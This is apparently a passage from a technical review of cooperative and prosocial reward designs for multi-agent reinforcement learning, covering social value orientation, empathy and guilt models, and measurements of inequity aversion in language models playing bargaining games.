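In their 2020 experiments, McKee and colleagues used the original penalty. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew a new group of five for each episode. The agents played Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples, where ruining one patch leaves the others intact.

For each game, they trained 12 uniform populations, four each with targets of 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, with targets drawn from normal distributions with means from 15° to 75° and standard deviations from about 6° to 11°. The table gives the populations' average results. Equality runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all agents get the same amount.

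| Population | Return, HarvestPatch | Return, Cleanup | Equality, HarvestPatch | Equality, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform 0° | 588 | −10 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Uniform 45° | 666 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Uniform 90° | 1,553 | 564 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 659 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 319 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
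| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The returns seem to be totals for all 30 agents, since the median return per agent in the mixed HarvestPatch populations was only about 28. They therefore can't be compared with the group totals in other Cleanup experiments.

Uniform altruists did best in HarvestPatch. In Cleanup, the mixed populations with a mean orientation of 75° earned more than three times as much as uniform altruists and shared the reward far more evenly. Populations with a mean of 45° or less earned almost nothing in Cleanup, whether uniform or mixed.

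McKee and colleagues chose the weight by trying several values with uniform altruists and keeping the best, 0.2 for HarvestPatch and 0.1 for Cleanup. Agents with a 45° target might have done better with a weight chosen for them. Because the choice favours uniform altruists, it is more striking that they did poorly compared with the mixed populations in Cleanup.

McKee and colleagues then looked at individual behaviour in one successful mixed population per game, each with a mean target of 75°. In Cleanup, an agent with a target 10° higher removed about 17 more units of waste per episode. Agents with higher targets also tended to clean while apples were still in view. In HarvestPatch, they more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents, which spread the harvest over more patches. The targets changed behaviour in the intended direction, although the agents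 generally acted more selfishly than their targets implied.

### Why altruists leave the work to a few

Uniformly altruistic populations collected a lot of reward in HarvestPatch, but their equality score of 0.29 is roughly what would result if nine of the 30 agents split all the reward equally and the rest got nothing. All the agents were motivated to let others have the reward, but they couldn't all do so. McKee and colleagues report that most agents worked or held back for the benefit of others, while a few took the apples. The agents kept these roles even when their partners changed.

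Psychologists had noticed something similar in two-person games. If one player is already acting for the other's benefit, the other often does better by accepting than by trying to be equally selfless, because two selfless players can get stuck, like two people who each insist that the other go through a door first.

Agents that share their rewards equally can still divide the work unfairly and inefficiently. In Wei and colleagues' reward-sharing pairs, only one agent cleaned. These pairs cleaned almost as much in total as pairs trained on the combination of altruism and fairness, but they earned 42% less reward.

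*SocialJax* compares different degrees of reward sharing. Guo and colleagues trained groups in which every agent kept part of its reward and divided the rest equally among the others. They varied how much another agent's reward counted relative to an agent's own, from 0 (no sharing) to 1 (full sharing). In Clean Up, the average return was 0 without sharing, 1,780 at 0.5 and 970 with full sharing. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some self-interest eases the credit-assignment problem. With full sharing, an agent may get the same reward whether it helped or did nothing.

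By contrast, the return in the open version of Harvest, where agents can reach every patch, rose from 70 at a ratio of 0.25 to 420 with full sharing. This matches the 2020 results, in which the most altruistic populations did best in HarvestPatch but not in Cleanup. A likely reason is that in Harvest all agents can hold back at once, whereas in Cleanup some have to clean while others eat.

Too much restraint can also waste apples. Guo and colleagues tested the 2020 penalty in the same open version of Harvest and got a return of 255 with altruistic agents, against 420 with full sharing. The altruists left about 38 apples on the map, compared with 24 under full sharing. Guo and colleagues explain that altruists may leave apples for others to pick, and in extreme cases nobody picks any. The penalty doesn't prevent this because it depends on how the harvest is divided, not on its size.

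### Variety or moderation?

McKee and colleagues conclude that mixed populations produce more general policies, meaning that agents can handle different groups instead of always playing one role. Their main evidence is the median return, which is low when a few agents take most of the reward. In HarvestPatch, it averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it averaged 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones.

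This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. The researchers trained no uniform population at 75°, so the best mixed populations differed from the uniform altruists in both average target and spread. The two kinds of population can be compared at the same average only at 45°, where variety made little difference. In HarvestPatch, mixed populations earned 764 and uniform ones 666, but the mixed results had a standard deviation of 236. In Cleanup, both earned almost nothing.

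Comparisons among mixed populations give only limited evidence that variety helps. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread of targets was associated with a higher median return when the average target was high. McKee and colleagues found no such clear effect in Cleanup, the game where mixed populations had the greatest advantage over uniformly altruistic ones.

The *SocialJax* results suggest another explanation, that agents do better in Cleanup if they are slightly less altruistic. In the groups that earned 1,780 there, all agents used the same sharing ratio, so their motives did not vary. In a group of seven, a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of arctan 3, or about 72°, in the weighted-sum formula. This is close to the average of the best mixed populations in 2020.

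With the original penalty, however, Guo and colleagues got a different pattern. Their returns in three of the games were:

| Target angle | Clean Up | Harvest, open version | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.02 | 80 | 12 |
| 22.5° | 0.06 | 69 | 60 |
| 45° | 51 | 68 | 160 |
| 67.5° | 1,060 | 238 | 162 |
| 90° | 1,411 | 255 | 162 |

Full altruism did better than 67.5° in Clean Up, which counts against the idea that moderation alone explains the 2020 result. But Guo and colleagues chose the weight using altruists and didn't test any angle between 67.5° and 90°. Training uniform populations at 75° with the 2020 set-up would be a much better test of whether variety helps.

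As the table shows, the same angle can have very different effects in different games. A 45° target produced almost perfect cooperation in Coins, but achieved little in Clean Up and did slightly worse than selfishness in Harvest. In Coins, a player can avoid hurting its partner by leaving a coin alone, and taking the coin has an immediate effect.

### Do mixed populations prepare agents for new partners?

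The median return is also only indirect evidence of general skill, because every partner came from the agent's training population. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) tested agents with partners they had not encountered in training. The researchers used the weighted-sum formula without fading totals.

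In three of their games, two players collect green resources for cooperation and red ones for defection. When one hits the other with a beam, both receive payoffs that depend on what they have collected. The payoffs follow three classic games:

- In the stag hunt, cooperating pays 4 if the partner cooperates and 0 otherwise, while defecting always pays 2.
- In chicken, defecting pays 5 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, while cooperating pays 3 and 2.
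- In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays 5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while cooperating pays 3 and 0.

Madhushani and colleagues trained four agents together with targets of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. They learned clearly different mixtures of cooperation and defection, whereas four selfish agents trained together behaved much alike. The same happened in a five-player game where some mushrooms feed the eater and others feed the other players. Agents with high targets ate more of the mushrooms that benefited others, while those with low or negative targets sometimes ate mushrooms that hurt both the eater and the food supply.

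The researchers then froze these agents and trained a selfish newcomer with them. In the stag hunt, the newcomer learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, while a newcomer trained with selfish partners learned only to defect. In chicken, the newcomer from the mixed group also adapted to its partner, but it cooperated with defectors and took advantage of cooperators by defecting against them.

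The agents then played with unfamiliar partners, including some that always cooperate, some that always defect, and some that reciprocate by copying the agent's last move. Scores in the table are scaled so that the worst agent in each test gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averaged over tests.

| Game | Newcomer trained with mixed partners | Newcomer trained with selfish partners | Selfish agent without this extra training |
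|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Chicken | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Mushrooms | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Training with mixed partners gave the newcomer a small advantage in the stag hunt, but training with selfish partners worked better in chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. In the mushroom game, both newcomers improved when they also trained with earlier, less skilled versions of their partners, and the one with selfish partners improved more. With only three training runs behind each result, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. Variety in SVO clearly produces variety in behaviour, but it doesn't reliably prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners.

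The prosocial agents also had a weakness in the prisoner's dilemma. Because their targets were high, they learned to cooperate whatever their partner did, so the selfish newcomer had no reason to cooperate and learned to defect every time. A full defector earns 5 against a full cooperator, who earns nothing.

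## Rewards modelled on empathy and guilt

A social value orientation fixes in advance how much other agents' rewards count, so a generous partner gets the same weight as a free-rider. An empathy-style reward depends on something the agent has to estimate, usually the other agent's situation, such as how much it can expect to earn from its current position. An agent that estimates this can help whoever is worst off. In an algorithm called LASE, the agent instead estimates how others' actions affect its own reward, so it helps those who have helped it.

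### Estimating another agent's situation

An agent can estimate another's situation by imagining itself in the same place. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, tried this with a simulated robot that shares a room with a wandering cat. The robot earns 1 point for each step it stays in operation, and when the two collide, one of them gets hurt. The robot learns from its own rewards how valuable each position is. It then imagines swapping positions with the cat, values the cat's position as if it were its own, and acts on a weighted average of the two values. The more weight the cat's position had, the fewer cats the robot hurt. The robot also survived for less time, because the cat was the only danger in the room and injuring it made it leave.

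This method assumes that the other agent likes and dislikes the same things. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, George and colleagues, 2023) relaxed that assumption. Suppose a first agent collects green pellets and a second collects red ones. The first agent trains a network to change the second agent's view as little as possible, so that the first agent's own values would lead it to choose the action the second agent took. The network should learn to swap the colours, and the first agent can then treat a red pellet as worth about as much to the second agent as a green one is to itself.

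Mohamed and colleagues estimated other agents' rewards more directly. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the same predictor to what the other agents see and do. The researchers tested this in Escape Room, a game with five agents. Three must pull a lever at the same time, and each loses 1 point, so that the two at the door can leave with 10 points each. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. Agents that valued the others' estimated rewards reached the best possible total of 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards. But the same agents always took the loss. Adding a running record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes spread the losses, but the group then scored only about a quarter of the maximum.

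### Noticing a need and caring about it

An accurate estimate of another agent's situation doesn't by itself make an agent helpful. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, separated the two in a game based on experiments with capuchin monkeys. One agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner who has none. Each agent's energy drops from high to low with a 10% chance per step, and the episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps. The agent with the food gets its reward from reducing its "drive", which measures how far its energy is from the desired level. In some conditions the researchers added the partner's drive:

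D = Dₛₑₗf + 0.5 · Dₚₐᵣₜₙₑᵣ.

An agent that could see its partner's energy but had only its own drive rarely passed food. With the combined drive, the agent passed food often, even if it couldn't see its partner's energy. Agents that had the combined drive and could see their partner's energy passed food more selectively, when the partner needed it.

Yoshida and Man then hid the partner's energy and showed the agent only an "expression", five numbers that both agents produce from their energy in the same way. The agent learned to read its energy from its own expression and applied the same reading to its partner's. In a version where the agent also had to carry the food across a small grid, pairs survived for about 350 steps when the agent only observed its partner, 2,150 with the combined drive, and 2,600 to 2,800 with both. The combined drive still gave about 1,600 steps when the agent had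 never learned to read expressions, so accurate reading explains only part of the benefit.

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) reports the same separation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its agents don't use reinforcement learning. They predict the partner's next move and choose the action with the best expected result, where λ is the weight given to the partner's payoff. At λ = 0, better prediction did not produce cooperation. When both agents had a λ of 0.3, they both cooperated in 20% of rounds. When both had a λ of 0.5, they did so in 83%.

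The same concern made an agent easy to exploit. An agent with a λ of 0.6 kept cooperating with a partner whose λ was 0, and earned 5 points less per round than the partner, the largest gap the game allows. Predicting the partner's defection did not protect the agent, because λ was fixed and the agent could not withdraw its concern.

### How LASE decides what to give

LASE, introduced in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024), is meant to solve this problem by making generosity depend on the partner. Each agent can give away part of its reward at every step. The giver loses what the others receive, so gifts don't change the group's total reward.

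To decide how much to give a partner, the agent first estimates its own future reward from the game, given what it sees and what everyone has just done. It then replaces the partner's action with each alternative, keeps everyone else's actions the same, and estimates its reward again. Averaging these estimates, weighted by how likely the partner was to choose each action, gives a baseline. The share of reward that agent i gives partner j is

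wᵢⱼ = (Q(actual action) − Σ p(a) · Q(a)) / ((N − 1) · (Qₘₐₓ − Qₘᵢₙ)).

Q is agent i's estimate of its own future reward, p(a) is the predicted probability that the partner takes action a, and N is the number of agents. The maximum and minimum are over the partner's possible actions. If the result is negative, the agent gives nothing.

Suppose there are four agents, and one agent's partner can either clean the river, which is worth 8 to the agent, or pick apples, which is worth 4. If the agent predicted a 25% chance of cleaning, the baseline is 5, and a partner that cleans gets (8 − 5)/(3 × 4), or 25%, of the agent's reward. If the agent predicted a 90% chance, the baseline is 7.6 and the partner gets about 3%.

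The predictions come from a perspective-taking module, which agents need because they see only part of the board. One network turns the agent's own view into a guess at what the partner sees. A second network, which has learned to act in the agent's own interest, predicts what the partner will do given that view. As in EMOTE, training favours guesses that lead to the right prediction and stay close to the agent's own view. The agent's main policy learns from the reward the agent keeps plus the gifts it receives.

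LASE rewards a partner for helping more than predicted, so a reliable partner gets little. Kong and colleagues show that in a two-player game with accurate estimates, the agent gives away a fraction 1 − p of its reward after its partner cooperates, where p is the predicted chance of cooperation, and nothing after its partner defects. A partner that cooperates half the time would therefore receive an average of a quarter of the agent's reward per round, and one that always cooperates would receive nothing.

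This also limits how much cooperation gifts can sustain. Kong and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1.2 and the cooperator gets −0.2. Solving their simplified learning rule for this game gives a stable cooperation rate of 83%. Above that rate, the gifts are too small to offset the gain from defecting. The full algorithm reached about 93% in practice.

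### Results and uncooperative partners

Kong and colleagues also tested LASE in four gridworld games:

- Coins, with two agents.
- A small version of Cleanup with four agents and no beams, where an agent has to walk to the waste to remove it.
- A stag hunt, where an agent can catch a hare alone for 1 point or join others to catch a stag and share 10.
- A snowdrift game, where clearing one of six piles costs an agent 4 points and gives everyone 6.

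They compared it with selfish agents, inequity-averse agents, agents rewarded for influencing others' actions, and LIO, an earlier method in which agents learn what rewards to give one another. They also trained agents to maximise the group's total reward, as an approximate upper limit.

LASE came close to the maximum totals of 20 in the stag hunt and 120 in the snowdrift game. It beat inequity aversion in all four games, though the group-reward agents did better in every game except the stag hunt. With eight agents on larger boards, the total rewards were:

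| Game | LASE | Inequity aversion | Influence | Selfish | LIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 56.5 | 20.8 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Snowdrift | 232.6 | 227.8 | 207.5 | 135.0 | 20.3 |

LASE's advantage over inequity aversion is large in Cleanup but only 2% in the snowdrift game. If each pile still gave every agent 6 points, clearing all twelve would have earned 528 points, so LASE earned less than half of the possible reward.

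In one four-agent Cleanup run, a single agent did all the cleaning and picked no apples. It received the most gifts, which narrowed the gap between it and the other agents. On an equality scale from 0 to 1, LASE scored 0.80 in Cleanup, inequity aversion 0.71, and the group-reward agents 0.50. Selfish agents scored 0.82, but only because they all earned almost nothing. The gifts make the division fairer only if they have value to the cleaner, because if they are just a training signal, the cleaner still ends up without apples.

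The perspective-taking module contributed less to performance than its place in the design suggests. When Kong and colleagues replaced its predictions with the assumption that every action was equally likely, performance fell only slightly, but the gifts grew by about a third in Cleanup and by about half in Coins. The module's main benefit was therefore that agents could cooperate with smaller gifts.

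To see how LASE treats partners that give nothing back, the researchers placed one LASE agent in Cleanup with an agent that always cleaned, one that always went for apples and one that acted at random. The LASE agent gave the largest share to the cleaner and the smallest to the apple-picker. The cleaner's large share seems to conflict with the rule that reliable partners get little. This is probably because the module predicts what a self-interested agent would do, so steady cleaning keeps exceeding the prediction.

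In another test, the LASE agent joined three selfish agents that were still learning. Its gifts led one of them to clean, while the LASE agent and the other two picked apples. When a group-reward agent replaced the LASE agent, it did all the cleaning and got no apples. The two groups earned similar total rewards, so the gifts protected the LASE agent with little loss to the group.

LASE's protection is limited because it can stop giving to a free-rider but can't punish one or keep it away from the apples. Its gifts also influence only partners that learn from them. And since the largest average gifts go to partners that cooperate unpredictably, a self-interested partner might do better by cooperating only some of the time. Kong and colleagues didn't test this.

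### Guilt about letting someone down

In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, guilt means being ahead of others. People also feel guilty when they disappoint someone, even if they are no better off themselves. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, turned this second meaning into a reward:

r* = rₛₑₗf − θ · max(0, φ − rₚₐᵣₜₙₑᵣ).

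Here φ is the payoff the agent thinks its partner expected, and θ is the agent's sensitivity to guilt. To estimate φ, the agent tracks how likely its partner is to cooperate and how likely the partner thinks it is that the agent will cooperate.

Nguyen and colleagues compared guilt aversion with inequity aversion in a gridworld stag hunt. If two agents catch the stag together, each gets a reward of 4. If both catch hares, each gets 2. If only one catches a hare, it gets 3 and its partner gets nothing. When agents started near the stag, the two motives worked about equally well. When they started near the hares, guilt-averse agents learned to cooperate faster.

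The theory behind this result also implies that a stubborn partner can take advantage of the agent indefinitely. Suppose the partner always hunts hares and expects 3, because it expects the agent to hunt the stag. If the agent hunts the stag, it gets nothing and the partner gets 3. If the agent hunts hares too, both get 2, and the partner gets 1 less than it expected. When θ is above 2, the agent's guilt over that shortfall outweighs the 2 it would gain, so it keeps hunting the stag alone. The same guilt removes the bad equilibrium in which both hunt hares. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test the agent with a stubborn partner.

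Mehta and Shah kept the idea of a partner's disappointment but took the guilt weight from their volunteers' happiness ratings. This weight measures how much more a volunteer's happiness fell after a partner's bad result when the volunteer had chosen the lottery than when the partner had.

They then trained two agents that took turns choosing between a safe payoff and a lottery for both of them. The agent making the choice learned from

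R = (rₛₑₗf − w · max(0, EV − rₚₐᵣₜₙₑᵣ)) / 30,

where EV is the lottery's average payoff and the guilt term applies only after a risky choice. In a typical lottery, each agent gets 15 points more or less than the average with equal probability. With the fitted weight of 1.118, the expected guilt is 1.118 × 15/2, or about 8.4 points. The lottery must therefore pay at least that much more than the safe option on average to be worth choosing.

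Only the fitted weight brought the agents close to the volunteers' rate of safe choices. The agents chose the safe option 15% of the time with a weight of 0.5 and 40% with a weight of 1. Mehta and Shah did not compare their method with inequity aversion, so the study doesn't show any gain over it. They describe the weight as neurally grounded, but they set it using only the happiness ratings, not brain data. An earlier imaging study of the same volunteers had linked this kind of guilt to the anterior insula, a brain region.

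The weight also has the wrong units, which is a more basic problem than its large uncertainty. It measures points on a happiness scale from 0 to 100 per bad outcome, but the reward formula uses it to convert one agent's lost payoff into another's. If the volunteers had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the weight would have been 0.11, and the agents would have behaved almost selfishly. The close match with human choices is therefore probably a coincidence.

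### Is this empathy?

Psychologists distinguish between understanding another's state, sharing the feeling and wanting to help. The word "empathy" is most justified for the agents that Yoshida and Man trained. These agents infer a partner's need from its outward signs, using their own as a reference. The need changes their own internal state, and they act to relieve the partner's need. If the agents can't infer the need, their help is less well aimed, and if the need doesn't affect their own state, they don't help. If empathy is defined by what it does, these agents have a simple form of it.

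The best argument against calling this empathy is that the designer set the agent's concern for its partner as a fixed weight of 0.5 on the partner's drive. In that respect, it is the same as a social value orientation, applied to energy levels instead of apples. The agent also has no feelings to share, as far as anyone knows. Albarracin and colleagues accept part of this objection and say that their λ represents only concern for the other's welfare, not shared emotion.

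LASE has a weaker claim to the word "empathy". Kong and colleagues base it on evidence that people's empathy depends on their relationship with the other person, but the algorithm tries to take the partner's perspective only to predict actions and never estimates how well the partner is doing. A partner that is stuck and can't help anyone gets nothing, however badly off it is. Kong and colleagues compare the largest gifts to people's happiness when someone they thought unkind helps them. That sounds more like gratitude, and "reciprocity" describes the behaviour better. The difference between understanding a partner and caring how it fares also matters for language models, since a prompt to empathise might improve a model's understanding of a partner without making it more willing to help.

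### What the agents need to know

Inequity aversion and the original social value orientation penalty both require an agent to know what every other agent earns. This is easy to arrange in a simulation but unrealistic for, say, self-driving cars from competing manufacturers. The newer methods differ in how far they remove this requirement:

| Method | Does it need others' true rewards? | What else it needs |
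|---|---|---|
| Swapping places (Bussmann and colleagues) | No | A view of the other's surroundings, and similar likes and dislikes |
| EMOTE (Senadeera and colleagues) | No | What the other sees and does, and comparable goals |
| Own reward model (Mohamed and colleagues) | No | What the others see and do during training |
| Shared drive (Yoshida and Man) | No | The partner's energy level, or expressions that work the same way in both agents |
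| LASE (Kong and colleagues) | No | The others' actions, and a way to transfer reward |
| Adjustable concern (Albarracin and colleagues) | Yes, the payoff table | The partner's past moves |
| Guilt about expectations (Nguyen and colleagues) | Yes, for every outcome | A label showing whether each agent cooperated |
| Guilt weight from happiness ratings (Mehta and Shah) | Yes, after each choice | The lottery's average payoff |

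Methods that estimate another agent's situation without seeing its rewards rely on some similarity between the agents. If an apple is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to its neighbour, an agent using its own reward model will value the neighbour's apple at 1, not 2. LASE avoids this problem because each agent uses only what the apple, or the cleaning that produced it, is worth to that agent itself.

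## Inequity aversion measured in language models

Language models may make choices as if they had guilt or envy, even though nobody programmed these motives into them. To test this, researchers put models through bargaining experiments that economists first ran on people, then estimate which weights in the Fehr–Schmidt formula would produce the same choices. In early estimates, models had higher guilt weights and lower envy weights than people. Much of that difference comes from how researchers calculated the weights, and fits on newer models give different results.

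### From offers to weights

The usual experiment is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if not, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive offer, so a selfish proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. People offer slightly more than 40% on average, according to the meta-analyses cited in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026).

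Rejections reveal envy. Suppose the pool is P and the responder's share is s, which is less than half. Accepting is worth s − α(P − 2s), where α is the envy weight, and rejecting is worth 0. The responder is indifferent when

α = s/(P − 2s),

so someone with an envy weight of 0.5 rejects anything below 25% of the pool.

Offers reveal much less about guilt. Each extra dollar offered costs the proposer a dollar and narrows the gap between the players by two, which reduces guilt by 2β, where β is the guilt weight. The proposer should offer exactly half if β is above 0.5, and as little as the responder is likely to accept if it is below 0.5. An offer close to half could come from guilt or from fear of rejection.

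The dictator game removes the fear of rejection, because the other player can't block the division. But *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) points out that a player with this kind of utility still gives either nothing or exactly half, so the gift shows only whether the guilt weight is above or below 0.5.

### The first estimates

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) gave the ultimatum game to nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The pools ranged from 2 to 10 dollars, and offers had to be in whole dollars. Six models passed a check that they could work out both players' payoffs. Their guilt weights were generally higher than the human ones, and their envy weights were generally lower. Llama 2 13B was an exception because it rejected every offer.

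*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) used a very similar design with Gemma-7B, a small Google model. It estimated an envy weight of 0.454 and a guilt weight of 0.542. The human values it cites are 0.6 to 1.0 for envy and 0.2 to 0.3 for guilt, so the model seems to reverse the human pattern of envy weighing more than guilt.

Gemma also accepts any positive offer, which doesn't fit its estimated envy weight of 0.454. A responder with that weight should reject any offer below 24% of the total, such as 2 dollars out of 10.

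The whole-dollar offers probably explain the conflict. The lowest positive offer is 1 dollar, and if the formula treats that as the point of indifference, it gives an envy weight of 1/(P − 2), where P is the pool in dollars. This is 0.125 for a pool of 10 dollars, 0.5 for 4 dollars and 1 for 3 dollars, with an average of 0.34 over pools from 3 to 10. A responder with no envy would get the same weights. The large pools are more informative, because accepting 1 dollar out of 10 is worthwhile only if the envy weight is at most 0.125. Gemma's envy therefore seems even weaker than the published figure.

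The guilt estimate has a worse problem, because both papers derive it from the average offer. Ross and colleagues calculate guilt as 1 minus the average share offered. Corazzini and colleagues report 0.542, which the same formula gives if the average offer was 45.8%. They report average offers of 46 to 48% when the prompt gave the players a gender.

This formula assigns higher guilt weights to proposers who offer less. GPT-5 mini offered 7.5% on average in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, so its guilt weight would be 0.92. People who offer 40% would get a weight of 0.60, higher than Gemma's. Applying the same formula to both removes the apparent difference between guilty models and less guilty people.

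The formula β = 1 − s/P would be correct if the player were choosing between keeping the whole pool P, leaving the other player nothing, and giving both players s. Keeping everything is worth P − βP, and the player is indifferent when that equals s. An ultimatum offer is a different choice, so the formula does not apply to it. Without the formula, the early result is only that Gemma offered nearly half the pool and accepted almost any offer. Its acceptances are good evidence of low envy, but its offers could reflect either guilt or caution.

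### Newer models

Araujo and Uhlig asked six models for an offer and the lowest share they would accept. The stakes ranged from 10 to 10,000 dollars, and the model either played for itself or advised a person. The table averages over these conditions. Its last column applies the responder formula to each model's average minimum acceptable share.

| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share | Implied envy weight |
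|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 33% | 16% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% | 1.3 |

Four of the six models have low envy, but the formula fits the two most generous models badly. Their average offers are 62% and 68%, which no positive guilt or envy weight can explain. Offering more than half reduces the proposer's payoff and leaves it with less than the responder, and an inequity-averse responder would already accept an equal split.

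A single pair of inequity-aversion weights doesn't describe one model well either. Llama 3.3 offered about 92% of a 10-dollar pot when playing another AI on its own behalf, but recommended offering about 20% when advising a person.

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, used the dictator game, where fear of rejection should play no part. Most of their open models gave away close to half, though Gemma 3 gave nothing. They also estimated guilt and envy weights, along with a noise term, for nine models. The paper reports the weights as logarithms and swaps the usual symbols for guilt and envy. When the weights are converted to ordinary numbers, guilt is between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight models and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick, while envy ranges from 1.1 to 3.3. Cook and colleagues conclude that most of the models dislike inequality more than people do.

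Offers in the dictator game can't determine a model's guilt weight, envy weight and noise separately. Because the pot is fixed, the predicted offers depend only on how steeply utility rises as the gift approaches half and how steeply it falls beyond half. Three parameters describe those two slopes, so many combinations fit equally well. For Microsoft's Phi 4, the published fit is a guilt weight of 1.48, an envy weight of 1.82 and noise of 0.31, but a guilt weight of 0.71, no envy and noise of 0.07 would predict the same offers. The offers are still enough to establish that the guilt weight is above 0.5 for eight of the nine models, at least in this game.

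*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) reports the most recent fits, for Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, each with roughly 30 billion parameters. The models first answered 15 sets of questions about dividing money or helping the environment, then played a public goods game, a commons game and a game in which low contributions risk a loss for both players. In each game, the partner was a script, and the prompt disclosed its rule. The fit allowed for short-sighted planning, repeated moves and random errors, so that a mistake would not automatically count as a preference.

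Without instructions about what to value, all three models gave almost no weight to the gap between the players' payoffs in both the questions and the games. They valued the partner's payoff about as much as their own in the questions, but almost only their own in the games.

These results can be expressed as guilt and envy weights. In a two-player game, an agent that is ahead and has a guilt weight of β values its partner's payoff at β and its own at 1 − β, so valuing both payoffs equally corresponds to a guilt weight of 0.5. But the models also valued the partner's payoff when they were behind, which makes the envy weight about −0.5. Together, these weights describe concern for the total payoff rather than inequity aversion. In the games, however, both weights were close to zero.

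The difference also affected the language models' earnings. When Abels and colleagues used the answers to predict the last round of each game, every language model earned more for itself than predicted. Statistical models fitted to choices in one game partly predicted choices in the others. So the language models seem to have somewhat stable tendencies in social dilemmas, but the standard questions don't measure them well.

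A model could also show an aversion to inequality when it divides things among other people, although it then has no share of its own to compare with theirs. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four 2024 models to find the fairest way to share out goods that people valued differently. The models rarely minimised inequality, although people often did. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently preferred equal outcomes when they could choose from a list, so the models may have had trouble partly with finding the equal division.

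### What a guilt-heavy agent would do

Under Fehr and Schmidt's condition for public goods games, an agent will join everyone else in contributing only if its guilt weight plus the return on a contributed token exceeds 1. An agent that really had Gemma's published guilt weight of 0.542 would contribute if the others did in the ten-player game described earlier, where the return is 0.5. It would not do so in a four-player game with a return of 0.4, which requires a guilt weight above 0.6, or in a seven-player game with a return of 0.23, which requires one above 0.77. A small change in the rules can therefore turn the same agent from a full contributor into a free-rider.

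An agent's expectations about others also matter, because guilt gives it no reason to contribute when nobody else does. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) shows that beliefs about a partner's guilt and envy can determine whether two players with these motives cooperate.

The same agent would rarely punish. Under Fehr and Schmidt's condition for a single enforcer, an agent with an envy weight of 0.454 in a group of four will punish only if removing one unit from a free-rider costs it less than about 0.10 units. In many experiments it costs a third of a unit. With an envy weight of 0.125, the limit falls to about 0.04. A group of guilt-heavy agents should therefore contribute willingly while the others do, but have little means of stopping a free-rider. Such agents would suit the Cleanup gridworld, where guilt led agents to clean the river, better than Harvest, where an envious enforcer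 was needed to protect the orchard.

The weights for language models can't be compared with those for the gridworld agents. The gridworld penalties recur at every step, so the guilt weight of 0.05 that worked best there can have about the same effect as a weight of 0.5 on final payoffs. Hughes and colleagues also chose the weights that made training succeed, whereas the weights for language models are meant to describe existing behaviour.

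### Are models repeating known experiments?

A language model may split a pot evenly because its training text describes people doing so. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) points out that language models have trained on most, if not all, published social science. One of Phi 4's explanations in the dictator game supports this possibility. It justified a gift of 40% on the grounds that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50%, which is true of the ultimatum game but irrelevant when rejection costs the proposer nothing.

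Ross and colleagues reworded the original experiments and tested whether models understood the payoffs, but they accept that this doesn't rule out memorisation. Araujo and Uhlig think memorisation plays little or no role, based on the reasons the models gave. This is weak evidence, since they also warn that such reasons don't reliably show how a model reached its offer. The large effects of stakes and opponents are stronger evidence against memorisation, because a model repeating one famous result should give roughly the same answer each time, though it could still be combining several remembered results.

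Disguising the game is a more direct test. When Cook and colleagues presented the dictator game as a currency trade, most models moved towards keeping everything. The models' reasoning suggested that the disguise worked partly by steering them away from the academic literature. But the disguise changed both what a model could recognise and what fairness might require, because trading with an institutional buyer is a different social situation from sharing money with a person. People, too, give less when the other player is more distant.

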